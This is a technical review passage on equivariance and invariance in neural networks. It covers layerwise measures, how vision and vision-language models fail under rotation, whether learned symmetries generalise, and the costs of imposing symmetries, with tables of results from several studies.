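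Convolutional networks were also more equivariant than vision transformers in their intermediate layers. The survey found no such difference, but it measured only the final scores, and equivariance can change a lot between the intermediate layers and the output. The averaging over positions near the end of a convolutional network seems to play a large part in making it invariant. Across six ImageNet models, which are too few to be conclusive, the more accurate ones tended to have more shift-equivariant early and middle layers, but accuracy had little relation to rotation equivariance in those layers.

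*SEIS* shows in more detail how these properties change with depth. Its equivariance score measures how well a linear map can relate the features of the original and transformed images, and its invariance score measures whether the features also stay aligned. The tests used tilts of up to 15°, shifts of up to 5% and scale changes of up to 10%. The figures below are from 2026 and are for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

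| Network | Equivariance from first to last layer | Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 0.94, falling to 0.51 | 0.14 at the output |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.44, rising to 0.59, then 0.47 | 0.03 to 0.06 throughout |
| Mixer-B/16 | 0.36, rising to about 0.60 | 0.03, rising to 0.12, then 0.09 |

The convolutional network starts out strongly equivariant and gradually loses information about position. The transformer has to build up equivariance after cutting the image into patches. This depends on its positional embeddings, and removing them after training lowered its average equivariance score from 0.56 to 0.47.

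These scores can be wrong for networks whose features move between channels. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) illustrates the general problem using a filter that detects vertical edges by subtracting one side from the other. Rotating the image by 180 degrees rotates the filter's output and reverses all its signs. This loses no information, but a measure that doesn't account for the reversal gives a large error.

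Their solution is to test only whether the features of the original and transformed images determine each other. They ran the filter on all 65,536 possible 4×4 images with two brightness levels and calculated the normalised mutual information between the two sets of features, which is 1 if each set determines the other. It was 1 for half-turns and 0.195 for quarter-turns, which make vertical edges horizontal, so the filter can no longer detect them.

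Real networks have too many possible feature values for this calculation, so Schlesinger and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares patterns of similarity between images. If rotating the images multiplies all their features by the same orthogonal matrix, the inner product between any two images' features stays the same, and CKA is exactly 1. The researchers tested CKA on networks that process point clouds. Lower values mean more equivariance in both columns.

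| Network | Lie derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in rotation equivariance | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary, trained with rotations | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary, trained without rotations | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The Lie derivative error ranks the exactly equivariant network last because the calculation uses a wrong assumption about how that network's features should behave. It ranks the untrained network first because that network's features are nearly constant. CKA ranks the networks correctly. SEIS also fails to detect equivariance when a rotation mixes the channels, as it does in steerable networks. These problems do not affect the survey's main result, because the correct behaviour of class scores is known.

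A CKA value of 1 does not prove that a layer is equivariant, and CKA is barely sensitive to aliasing. Still, it let Schlesinger and colleagues compare many kinds of network without guessing how their features transform. Augmentation made the last layer more consistent on most of their tasks, including recognising images and predicting fluid flow. It did not help with colouring greyscale photographs, perhaps because that task depends more on texture than on position.

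Researchers still disagree about whether augmentation makes individual layers equivariant. Kvinge and colleagues trained ordinary and steerable networks on randomly rotated digits until all were more than 98% accurate. The ordinary networks' layers were much less equivariant, so Kvinge and colleagues concluded that these networks must become invariant in some other way. However, the study's main measure assumes that each channel of an ordinary network rotates independently, so it would miss rotated copies of a feature in different channels.

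*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* supports the opposite conclusion, but its theory assumes a network that is exactly equivariant as a whole. Trained networks are only approximately equivariant, and mostly on images like those they trained on. The density-map model described earlier shows that a trained network's outputs can turn correctly even when its internal features do not.

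### Quarter-turns

Large rotations expose failures that the survey could not detect. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tested the small pretrained version of DINOv2. They trained a linear classifier on its frozen features to segment photographs from VOC2012. Then they transformed the photographs, calculated the features, undid the transformation on the features, and applied the same classifier. The score is the mean overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect.

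They did the same with two modified versions of DINOv2. One has no positional information at all, and the other knows only the distances between patches. These are the results from November 2026:

| Change to the photograph | DINOv2 | No positions | Distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.762 | 0.757 | 0.769 |
| Shift, wrapping around at the edges | 0.760 | 0.757 | 0.769 |
| Upside-down flip | 0.476 | 0.482 | 0.499 |
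| Quarter-turn | 0.456 | 0.436 | 0.445 |

Shifting the image barely changed DINOv2's score, but rotating it by a quarter-turn lowered the score by 40%. The rotation also lowered the score of a version without positional encoding. Rearranging the patches cannot affect that version, so its score must have fallen because the contents of each patch had turned. Better positional encoding would therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

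The experiment may overstate how much information the rotation destroys, because the linear classifier was trained only on features of upright photographs. If a quarter-turn moves information from some channels to others in a regular way, a classifier trained on turned photographs as well could recover some of the lost accuracy. Without that retraining, the model is still less accurate on turned photographs.

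The contrast with the survey makes sense if networks mainly learn the symmetries in their training images. People usually hold a camera roughly level, so photographs show objects in many positions and at slight tilts, but few scenes are sideways or upside down. The size of a transformation matters less than how often it appears in the training data. The ImageNet-100 experiments described earlier give more direct evidence, since training an ordinary network on rotated photographs removed most of its weakness on them.

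### Vision-language models

Models that combine an image encoder with a language model train on far more images than the classifiers of 2022, but they still handle rotation poorly. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested four image encoders on pictures of written characters. In all four, the features of a character and its rotated copy became less similar as the angle increased, and DINOv2's features changed the most.

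They then showed pairs of images to complete vision-language models and asked whether the second image was a rotation of the first. Half the pairs were true rotations, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Photographs | Sketches of objects | Characters from 50 scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.5% | 92.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.7% | 86.5% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 77.7% | 57.3% | 54.2% |
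| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.6% | 52.8% | 56.6% |

The photographs and sketches were rotated by multiples of 90° and the characters by 10° to 90°, so the last column is not strictly comparable with the others. Most errors were missed rotations. For example, Qwen3-VL-30B recognised only 29% of the true rotations among the photographs but produced no false positives.

The same models named the object in the photographs almost perfectly. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising familiar objects instead of reasoning about shape. But the naming test is weak evidence of invariance, because each pair included the original image and a model could name the object from that image alone.

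Some errors also seem to come from how the models interpret the question. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the share of rotated Malayalam characters that GPT-5.2 recognised from 34% to 85%, while its accuracy on the false pairs fell only from 94% to 91%. The same examples did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To recognise how far an image has been rotated, a language model needs features that change with rotation in a way it can interpret. A perfectly invariant encoder would give the same features for every orientation, so a language model that received only those features could not recognise the rotation.

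Two other benchmarks test this skill. In *RotBench* (2025), models had to identify the orientation of a photograph. In August 2025, OpenAI's and Google's models were nearly perfect on upright photographs, and several, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified more than 70% of the upside-down ones. All the models had difficulty telling a 90° turn from a 270° turn. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a model sees an image of text and must predict what the image will show after a rotation. In June 2026, many models could read both the original and the rotated image, but their accuracy at predicting the second from the first was close to zero.

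The newest OpenAI and Google models in these tests are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the figures may already be out of date. Results vary widely between the models in the table, which suggests that the weakness is not a fixed property of the design.

### Sideways photos in 3D reconstruction

Rotated images are also a practical problem. Many phones and cameras store portrait photos sideways, with a tag specifying how to rotate them. Shi and Gong (2026), in *Which Way Is Up?*, tested five models that estimate camera positions and a 3D scene from a set of photos. As of October 2026, four of the five ignored the tag.

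Each test used 12 photos of one scene. The accuracy score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how closely the model recovers the directions and relative positions of each pair of cameras. Errors of more than 30° get no credit. Shi and Gong corrected for the known rotation before scoring, so predicting a sideways camera did not in itself lower a model's score.

| Model | Accuracy, all photos upright | Loss with three photos sideways |
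|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| VGGT | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| π³ | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| MapAnything | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

Photos that were already sideways in ETH3D, a standard benchmark, caused losses of 0.04 to 0.29, so the effect does not depend on artificial rotation. The most robust model, VGGT-Ω, is a simplified version of VGGT designed for training at a much larger scale. This suggests that scale may improve robustness, but the models differ in too many ways to be sure.

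The damage can spread to upright photos. MapAnything's score for pairs of upright photos fell from 0.58 when the whole set was upright to 0.44 when some photos in the set were sideways. The models' confidence was a poor guide to which photos were rotated. Depth Anything 3 gave a rotated photo lower confidence than an upright one from the same set in 70% of comparisons, and MapAnything did so in 62%, where chance would give 50%.

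One remedy is to turn the photos upright first, but the available tools are imperfect. A model that estimates the direction of gravity corrected 97% of the photos that Shi and Gong had turned sideways and recovered 84% to 98% of the lost accuracy, but it corrected only 15% of upside-down photos. Two orientation classifiers handled both cases well, but they turned 3% to 5% of upright photos the wrong way, which lowered every model's accuracy by 0.03 to 0.06 on sets with no rotated photos.

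### Changes of viewpoint

Unlike turning the camera, walking around an object hides some of its surfaces and reveals others, so rearranging the pixels of one view cannot produce the other. The layers described earlier, which build in rotations and shifts of the image plane, do not cover this case.

Even so, a large change of viewpoint can reduce performance less than a quarter-turn of the image. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) reports how well models segment objects from new angles, given labelled examples from other angles. DINOv2's mean overlap was 0.763 with examples at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, and 0.728 with an example only at 0° and new views up to 90° away. Its successor, DINOv3, did best at every level of difficulty. The dataset and method differ from those of the quarter-turn experiment, so the scores aren't directly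 comparable. The small loss makes sense, because photographs often show the same kind of object from different sides.

Averages like these can hide particular angles at which a model fails. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, searched for such angles in nine pretrained models. They used 3D models of household objects, each shown from 72 directions spaced 5° apart. For a view $v$ with a set $N$ of neighbouring views, their instability score is the average distance between the features of $v$ and those of its neighbours:

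$$\text{instability}(v)=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{u\in N}d\big(f(v),f(u)\big).$$

They labelled the 3% of views with the highest scores as unstable and divided these into two kinds. In accidental views, the camera happens to line up with the object in a way that hides its shape, as when a painting is seen exactly edge-on. The others are probably rare in the training data.

Accuracy was much lower for rare and accidental views than for stable ones. A linear classifier on DINOv2's features was 95% accurate for stable views, 76% for rare views and 72% for accidental ones. For CLIP, an encoder trained on pairs of images and captions, the figures were 90%, 74% and 63%. A vision-language model built on CLIP described a dresser seen from an accidental view as a book, and a mattress seen from a rare view as a computer.

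The nine models' lists of accidental views overlapped fairly well (0.52 on average), but their lists of rare views hardly overlapped (0.12). Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the low overlap to differences in the models' training data, architecture and training methods. More varied training images might therefore make the rare views easier to recognise. An edge-on painting is a harder case, because the image does not contain the information needed to recognise it.

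## Does a learned symmetry extend to transformations not seen in training?

An ordinary network trained on rotated images usually works on new images at the same angles. It is much less reliable when a class appears in a pose that was missing from the training images of that class, even if other classes appeared in that pose. Small transformers that work on point coordinates do better, and can handle rotations, shifts and changes of scale well beyond their training range. Exact built-in equivariance guarantees the same error at every angle in the group, but that error may be high.

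Suppose a network has trained on rotated digits. There are three ways to test whether it has learned that rotation leaves a digit's class unchanged:

- Train it on every digit at all angles, then test it on new handwriting at the same angles.
- Train it on every digit at angles below 90°, then test it at larger angles.
- Train it on every digit at all angles except for upright 5s, then test it on upright 5s.

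A network can pass the test on new handwriting by learning separately what each digit looks like at each angle. Passing the other two tests is better evidence that it has learned a general rule about rotation.

### One class with a missing pose

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, rotated every MNIST digit to eight evenly spaced angles and removed the upright images of one digit from the training set. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer, and repeated the experiment for each of the ten digits.

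All three networks did well on new images in the poses they had trained on, but their accuracy was much lower on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

Using more closely spaced angles helped, and with enough of them the networks classified the missing pose correctly. This doesn't show that they had learned the symmetry. The nearest training pose is 45° away with eight angles but only 6° with 60, so with 60 a network can recognise an upright 5 because it looks like a slightly tilted one.

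### Why the other classes do not help

Perin and Deny explain the failure with the neural tangent kernel described earlier, which they treat as a measure of the similarity between two images in an infinitely wide network.

The simplest case has two images, A and B, with labels +1 and −1, each in $N$ poses. One pose of A is missing from the training set. Place all $2N$ images around a circle, alternating between A and B, and suppose that the similarity of two images depends only on how far apart they are on the circle. Each row of the kernel matrix $K$ is then the previous row shifted by one place, so the matrix has waves around the circle as its eigenvectors. Let $\lambda_k$ be the eigenvalue of the wave with $k$ cycles. The labels alternate between +1 and −1, which makes them the fastest wave, with $N$ cycles. The error on the missing image is

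$$\varepsilon=\frac{1/\lambda_N}{\text{mean of }1/\lambda_k\text{ over all the waves}}.$$

This follows from a standard formula for kernel regression, in which the error on a left-out example $i$ is $\varepsilon = (K^{-1}y)_i/(K^{-1})_{ii}$, where $y$ contains the labels. Because $y$ is an eigenvector, the numerator has size $1/\lambda_N$. The diagonal entries of $K^{-1}$ are all equal, so each is the mean of the inverse eigenvalues. If the true label is 1, the prediction is $1-\varepsilon$, which has the right sign when $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

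We can work this out by hand for two images, A and B, with two poses each. Let $a$ be the similarity between the two poses of the same image and $b$ the similarity between any pose of A and any pose of B. Each pose has similarity 1 to itself. The eigenvalues of the similarity matrix are $1+a+2b$, $1-a$ (twice) and $1+a-2b$, and $\lambda_N$ is the last of these.

| Similarity of two poses, $a$ | Similarity of A to B, $b$ | Error, $\varepsilon$ | Prediction (correct label 1) |
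|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

In every row, the network trained on both poses of B with the same label. If it had learned from B that turning an image preserves its class, it would predict 1 for the missing pose of A every time. Instead, the prediction depends only on the similarities. It is accurate when the classes are far apart (small $b$) and the poses of each image are close together (large $a$). The kernel determines these similarities, so they depend on the architecture as well as the images.

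If the network is invariant by design, its kernel does not distinguish between poses of an image. As $a$ approaches 1, the eigenvalue $1-a$ approaches zero, the mean of the inverse eigenvalues grows without limit, and the error goes to zero. Perin and Deny show that this happens for shifts in a convolutional network that averages its features over all positions at the end, provided the image wraps around at its edges. If the last layer is fully connected instead, the error is no longer guaranteed to go to zero.

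Real digits do not alternate evenly around a circle, so Perin and Deny averaged the entries of the kernel matrix to force it into this pattern. They had no theoretical justification for this step, but the formula then closely matched the exact kernel error for fully connected networks and for convolutional networks with a fully connected last layer. It also roughly matched trained networks of finite width. In a test with all ten digits, the predicted accuracy and a trained network's accuracy both rose gradually as the number of angles increased, without the sudden jump one might expect if the network had learned the rule.

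The convolutional network with averaging at the end made surprisingly small errors on rotated digits, although its design does not make it invariant to rotation. Perin and Deny suspect that it detects local patterns that rotated copies of a digit share. The formula was less accurate for this network.

### What the infinite-width theory leaves out

In the infinite-width limit, training cannot change which images the network treats as similar. A finite network learns features, so its kernel, which measures this similarity, changes during training. If training on nine digits taught the network to treat rotated copies of any image as similar, $a$ would rise for the tenth digit too, and the missing pose would become easier to classify.

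The digit experiments suggest that this did not happen to a useful extent, since the networks that failed had ordinary widths and were trained in the usual way. But Perin and Deny accept that it might with other datasets, deeper networks or differently scaled starting weights. They also point to methods that train on pairs of images related by a transformation, some of which partly generalise 3D rotations to new classes of object. Their conclusion that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry is well supported for small networks on digits, but not for large pretrained models.

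The theory is consistent with the earlier result that infinite ensembles become exactly equivariant, because that result requires training on every transformed copy of every training image, and here one pose is missing.

### Rare classes

A class can also lack variety because it has few examples. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks apply what they learn from common classes to rare ones. They used Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, cut down so that its classes ranged from 4,828 images to five. They made one version with random rotations, one with varied background brightness, and one with thickened or thinned strokes. Each image received a single fixed transformation, so a class with five images showed only five rotations.

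They then transformed test images and measured how much the predicted class probabilities changed. For all three transformations, the networks were less invariant on smaller classes. The results are averages over 30 datasets, each with a different random choice of which classes were rare.

Showing the rare classes more often later in training made the networks more invariant, but a large gap remained. Repeating the same five images does not add new rotations. In another test, every class had the same number of original images, and the larger classes differed only in having more transformed copies. The trend was the same, so it came mainly from the variety of transformations rather than of handwriting.

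These results do not rule out some transfer, since the networks might have done even worse on the rare classes without the common ones. The problem is not limited to rare classes or convolutional networks. In Perin and Deny's later experiment, the incomplete class had plenty of images in seven of the eight poses, and the vision transformer also failed.

As a partial remedy, Zhou and colleagues trained a generative model to produce realistic variations of an image without using the image's class, then used it to augment the rare classes. This made the classifier more invariant on those classes and improved accuracy averaged equally over classes, including on a dataset of traffic signs. But the method needs a generative model that can learn the transformation. Zhou and colleagues applied the method to brightness and stroke thickness, not rotation, because they knew of no model of this type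 that had learned to rotate images.

### Larger transformations than in training

The results are more positive when every class has the same gap in its training data. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained small transformers on point clouds from all ten ModelNet10 classes with small transformations applied, then tested them on larger transformations.

| Transformation | Training range | Test range |
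|---|---|---|
| Rotation, with or without reflection | 0° to 90° | 90° to 180° |
| Shift | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Enlargement | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |

The objects' coordinates run from −1 to 1, so the largest shifts move an object by more than its own width.

The transformer remained approximately invariant in the unseen ranges. Santos-Escriche and colleagues compared it with two networks of similar size, about 51,000 weights. DeepSets processes each point separately and adds up the results. PointNet also has small subnetworks that can learn to turn each object to a standard pose. All three networks handled changes of scale well. On rotations and reflections, the transformer was almost as accurate as PointNet, even though it had no component designed for alignment. Shifts were hardest for every network. The transformer did slightly better than PointNet on them, while DeepSets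 did little better than guessing.

The transformer also extrapolated when predicting a property of small molecules. Training on more views from the restricted range improved its results on the larger, unseen transformations, although its results on shifts were again weaker. In equivariant tasks, such as predicting which way a surface faces at each point, its error was low and its outputs mostly transformed correctly, both within the training range and beyond it.

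The rotation test may be somewhat easier than it appears. Many ModelNet10 objects are furniture, and a table or dresser can look much the same after a half-turn, so some large rotations may produce shapes close to those in the training set.

### Why the transformer extrapolates and the digit networks do not

The two studies give their networks different inputs. An attention score in the point-cloud transformer compares two points of the same object. Both points rotate together, so their inner product is the same whether the object turns by 30° or 150°. A network that relies on these inner products at small angles can therefore use them at large ones. The kernel of a fully connected image network compares a whole test image with a whole training image, and only the test image has been rotated. For example, an image with one bright pixel near a corner has an inner product of zero with a copy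 of itself rotated by 90°, because the bright pixels do not overlap. The kernel's value for this pair is no higher than for two unrelated images with no overlap.

DeepSets also receives coordinates but extrapolates poorly, so coordinates alone are not enough for good extrapolation. The transformer also has attention and layer normalisation, which suit these symmetries. Training still has to make the network use these operations, but it does not have to create a separate response for each angle. For shifts, the network must learn to subtract a reference point, which may be why they are harder. In images, shifts are easier because a convolutional network that averages over positions can be exactly invariant to them.

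The tasks also differ. In the point-cloud experiment, no class appears at large rotations during training, so those rotations are not associated with any particular class. In the digit experiment, every upright training image belongs to one of the other nine classes. The network can therefore reduce its training loss by treating an upright pose as evidence against the incomplete class, which makes it less likely to recognize that class when it appears upright in the test.

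The transformer's success shows that learned invariance can extend to new angles when the architecture has a suitable way to compute it, but this does not refute the kernel theory. Santos-Escriche and colleagues did not test their transformer with rotations removed from only one class, so it is unclear whether it would pass that test.

### More data or more angles?

If a network fails at unseen angles, one could add more training examples at the familiar angles or train on more angles. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) compares these options for networks that predict how a simulated 3D point cloud will change after an action. The networks compress the cloud into a list of numbers and predict what the list will be after the action. A network that predicted no change would have an error of 1.

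The experiment used a network with built-in equivariance to 3D rotations and about 17,000 weights, and an ordinary network with about 125,000 weights. Both trained on point clouds rotated by 0° to 90° about a single axis, with the same number of training steps for every dataset size.

| Training examples | Equivariant, all rotations | Ordinary, training angles | Ordinary, all rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
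| 16 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2.03 |
| 64 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 2.07 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
| 512 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 3.15 |

Training on more examples made the ordinary network better at the training angles but did not make it useful at other angles. With 512 examples, its error on all rotations was more than 14 times its error on the training angles.

Part of this failure came from the fixed number of training steps. When Wang instead fixed the number of passes through the data, the ordinary network's error on all rotations fell from 2.25 with 512 examples to 0.64 with 2,048. It then rose to 0.96 with 8,192 examples, as the network fitted the training angles more closely.

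Augmenting the training data with rotations from the whole group removed this barrier. The ordinary network's error across all rotations kept falling as the dataset grew and eventually dropped below the equivariant network's. Wang concludes that the barrier came from limited coverage of the rotations, not from the amount of data. The augmented network was still only approximately equivariant, with an equivariance error hundreds of thousands of times larger than the equivariant network's. This difference matters only for applications that need near-exact symmetry.

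Wang's ordinary network and the transformer of Santos-Escriche and colleagues both received coordinates, but Wang's network extrapolated much less well. The two differed in architecture, and Wang's had also trained on rotations about only one axis. In a related test, its worst errors came from rotations about a new axis.

Some parts of a prediction extrapolate better than others. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a block, Wang trained an ordinary network on a limited range of orientations. On orientations outside that range, its error for the pusher's position rose from 0.002 to 0.089, which is still small. Its error for the block's orientation rose from 0.77 to 2.33, much worse than predicting no change. The pusher moves almost in proportion to the command, and a network can extend a nearly linear relationship beyond its training data more easily than a complicated one.

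### What built-in equivariance guarantees

For an exactly equivariant model $f$, a correct label $y$ and a loss that stays the same when prediction and label transform together,

$$\ell\big(f(gx),\,gy\big)=\ell\big(g f(x),\,gy\big)=\ell\big(f(x),\,y\big).$$

The error on a transformed example therefore equals the error on the original, whether or not the transformation appeared in training. The classifier gives a particular 5 the same label at every angle in the group, so if it mistakes the upright 5 for a 3, it makes the same mistake at every other angle. Likewise, in the missing-pose test, if the network recognises a tilted copy of a particular 5, it must also recognise the upright copy.

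The guarantee does not limit the size of the error, and it holds even for random weights. In Wang's experiment with 512 examples, the equivariant network had an error of 0.43 at every angle, while the ordinary one had an error of 0.22 at the training angles. On recorded movements of a real robot arm, the two kinds of network had similar errors in the original orientation (0.003 and 0.004). When Wang rotated the recordings mathematically, the equivariant network's error did not change, while the ordinary network's average error grew elevenfold.

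A system is equivariant only if every part of it is. Wang used the block-pushing models to plan a robot's actions and then rotated the whole task. With an equivariant model and a planner that treated all directions alike, the final error in the block's angle changed by less than 0.0001° in each of 48 tasks. When the planner instead limited each coordinate of the action separately, which allowed larger moves along the diagonals, the error changed by up to 34° in individual tasks, though these changes roughly cancelled out on average.

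### Between the built-in angles

Many networks have only a finite set of rotations built in. If a model is equivariant to 45° turns, its behaviour on upright images determines its behaviour at 45°, 90° and so on, but not at 10°. Training it mostly on upright scenes therefore does not guarantee that it will work at 10°.

*EquiVLA* (2026) tests this gap in simulated robot control. The researchers started with GR00T N1.5, a model that produces movements from camera images and a written instruction, and replaced the component that generates the movements with one that is equivariant to 45° turns. The full version also averages visual features over the eight turns of the image, which makes the features approximately equivariant. The researchers then rotated the objects and the robot's gripper about the centre of the scene by −25° to 25°, in steps of 5°, and measured how often the robot completed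 its task.

| Model | Success at 0° | Success at 10° | Average over 11 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.4% | 25.0% | 33.0% |
| Equivariant movements only | 95.2% | 56.6% | 40.3% |
| Full EquiVLA | 98.0% | 54.4% | 43.7% |

The equivariant models lost less of their performance at 10°, but all three models deteriorated badly beyond 15° in either direction. Making the visual features equivariant as well raised the average slightly but did not help at 10°.

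The advantage at 10° cannot follow directly from the 45° symmetry. It may come from features that change more smoothly with angle, or from better learning overall, since the equivariant models also performed better without any rotation. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

The test also departed from the symmetry because the researchers rotated the scene but not the camera images, and the camera looked down at a slant. Rotating objects under a slanted camera changes their perspective, so the new image is not a rotated copy of the old one. Even a model with every rotation angle built in would have had no exact guarantee on this test.

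Building in more angles narrows the gaps between them but takes more computation. Going from eight angles to 16 raised EquiVLA's average success on its standard tasks from 92.6% to 94.3%. It also raised the time per control step from 194 to 243 milliseconds, compared with 64 for the original GR00T N1.5.

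## When does imposing a symmetry do harm?

A printed 6 turned upside down is a 9. A classifier that is invariant to all rotations must give both the same label, so it gets at least one wrong however long it trains. Imposing a symmetry can reduce accuracy even when the transformation never changes a label, because an object's orientation often helps to identify it.

### The lowest possible error

Suppose a dataset contains a 6 with probability 0.3, a 9 with probability 0.4, and a 0 in two positions with a combined probability of 0.3. A half-turn exchanges the 6 with the 9 and one 0 with the other. A classifier that is invariant to half-turns must therefore give the 6 and the 9 the same label. The 0s cause no conflict because they already share a label. Labelling both the 6 and the 9 as "9" gives an error of 30%, the lowest possible, while labelling both as "6" gives 40%.

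Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove the general version. If $p(z)$ is the probability of image $z$ and $f(z)$ is its correct label, any invariant classifier $h$ satisfies

$$\text{error}(h)\;\ge\;\sum_{\text{orbits }O}\;\min_{y}\sum_{\substack{z\in O\\ f(z)\neq y}}p(z).$$

A sufficiently flexible invariant classifier reaches this bound by giving each orbit its most common label. More training data cannot lower it.

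When the target is a number, an invariant model's best answer for an orbit is the average of the correct values in that orbit, so its lowest possible mean squared error is the target's variance within orbits. For example, if an image has the value 1, its copy rotated by 180 degrees has the value 3, and both are equally common, the best answer is 2, with a squared error of 1.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues used digit classification to test the bound, with a network invariant to all eight symmetries of the square. If the ten digits are equally common and every 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, the network cannot tell 6s from 9s, so its accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

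| Digits | Network | All | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | Ordinary | 96.6% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 94.9% | 93.7% | 96.1% |
| Printed | Invariant | 92.5% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 63.1% | 95.9% | 76.2% |
| Handwritten | Ordinary | 98.2% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| Handwritten | Invariant | 96.2% | 91.8% | 95.0% | 93.7% | 97.7% | 95.3% |

The invariant network slightly exceeded 90% on printed digits, probably because a 9 turned upside down is not quite a 6 in some fonts. On handwriting, overall accuracy fell by only two percentage points, but accuracy on the 2s fell by almost seven, the most of any digit, since a handwritten 2 flipped upside down resembles a 5. Accuracy on the 8s rose slightly.

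### An almost correct symmetry

A slightly wrong symmetry can still be worth imposing when data is scarce. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* describes this as a trade-off between approximation and generalisation, in which the constraint makes the model less able to fit the true function but better at learning from few examples.

In the earlier linear model on 8×8 images, an almost correct quarter-turn constraint helped only up to a certain number of examples. A designer may be able to impose only the part of the symmetry that holds exactly. Suppose half-turns leave the target unchanged, and quarter-turns break the symmetry by 1% of the noise variance $\sigma^2$, as before. Imposing only half-turn invariance leaves 32 free weights. The approximate errors, in units of $\sigma^2$, are as follows.

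| Examples | No constraint ($64/n$) | Half-turns ($32/n$) | Quarter-turns ($0.01+16/n$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.050 |
| 1,600 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 6,400 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0125 |

With 400 examples, the larger but slightly wrong symmetry gives the lowest error. With 6,400, the smaller, exact one does.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

The error bound counts only conflicts between images that actually occur in the data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) therefore distinguishes three cases, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues later defined separately for each image and transformation:

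- **Correct equivariance:** the transformed image can occur in the data, and its label is what the model's symmetry implies.
- **Incorrect equivariance:** the transformed image can occur, but its label is different.
- **Extrinsic equivariance:** the transformed image never occurs.

One task can contain all three kinds of equivariance. Under a half-turn, a 0 has correct equivariance, a 6 has incorrect equivariance, and a 4 has extrinsic equivariance because an upside-down 4 is not a digit. Adly's misaligned rotations, which often averaged points from different classes, were a case of incorrect equivariance.

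Incorrect equivariance always limits accuracy, but the 2022 paper suggested that extrinsic equivariance might help a network learn. Geiping and colleagues found a benefit from training on upside-down photographs, which fits this idea.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues show that extrinsic equivariance can also do harm. Suppose the points (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) have one label, and (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1) have another. The sign of the third coordinate separates the classes. A classifier required to ignore that sign isn't forced to give points with different labels the same prediction, because the mirror image of each point is absent from the data. But it has to use the first two coordinates, where no straight line separates the classes, so a linear classifier gets at most three of the four points right. A more flexible classifier could succeed, but only by learning a harder rule.

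Imposing a symmetry also hurt performance in a simulated robot task. The robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, and the two sides of the workspace were slightly different shades of grey. An ordinary network could tell left from right directly and succeeded 99.5% of the time. A network equivariant to left–right flips had to learn to tell the sides apart by their shades and succeeded only 71.5% of the time.

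### A symmetric task with asymmetric data

A cup is still a cup when its photograph is upside down, so the task of naming it is symmetric under rotation. The data is not, because photographs are mostly upright, and a rotation-invariant classifier cannot use the clues this provides. For example, a blue area at the top of a photograph is probably sky, while one at the bottom may be water.

*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for asymmetry in a dataset. The test randomly transforms half of the examples and trains a small network to distinguish them from the untouched ones. If the data is already symmetric, the network cannot tell them apart, and its accuracy on held-out examples is about 50%.

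For quarter-turns, the highest possible accuracy is 87.5%, because a quarter of the random turns are by 0° and change nothing. For partly aligned data, the highest possible accuracy is between 50% (chance) and 87.5%. If an image appears upright 70% of the time and in each other position 10% of the time, the best rule is to call upright images untouched and all others transformed. This rule is right for 70% of the untouched images and 75% of the transformed ones, or 72.5% overall.

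MNIST scored 86.9%, close to the maximum for quarter-turns. ModelNet40 scored 93.9% for three-dimensional rotations, and some of its classes were more strongly aligned than others. Lawrence and colleagues then measured how much rotation invariance reduced performance on each dataset.

| Training | Test examples | MNIST | ModelNet40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | Original | 98.8% | 78.1% |
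| Augmentation | Original | 97.6% | 62.0% |
| Built-in equivariance | Original | 98.0% | 60.1% |
| No augmentation | Rotated | 40.7% | 16.9% |
| Augmentation | Rotated | 97.6% | 62.4% |

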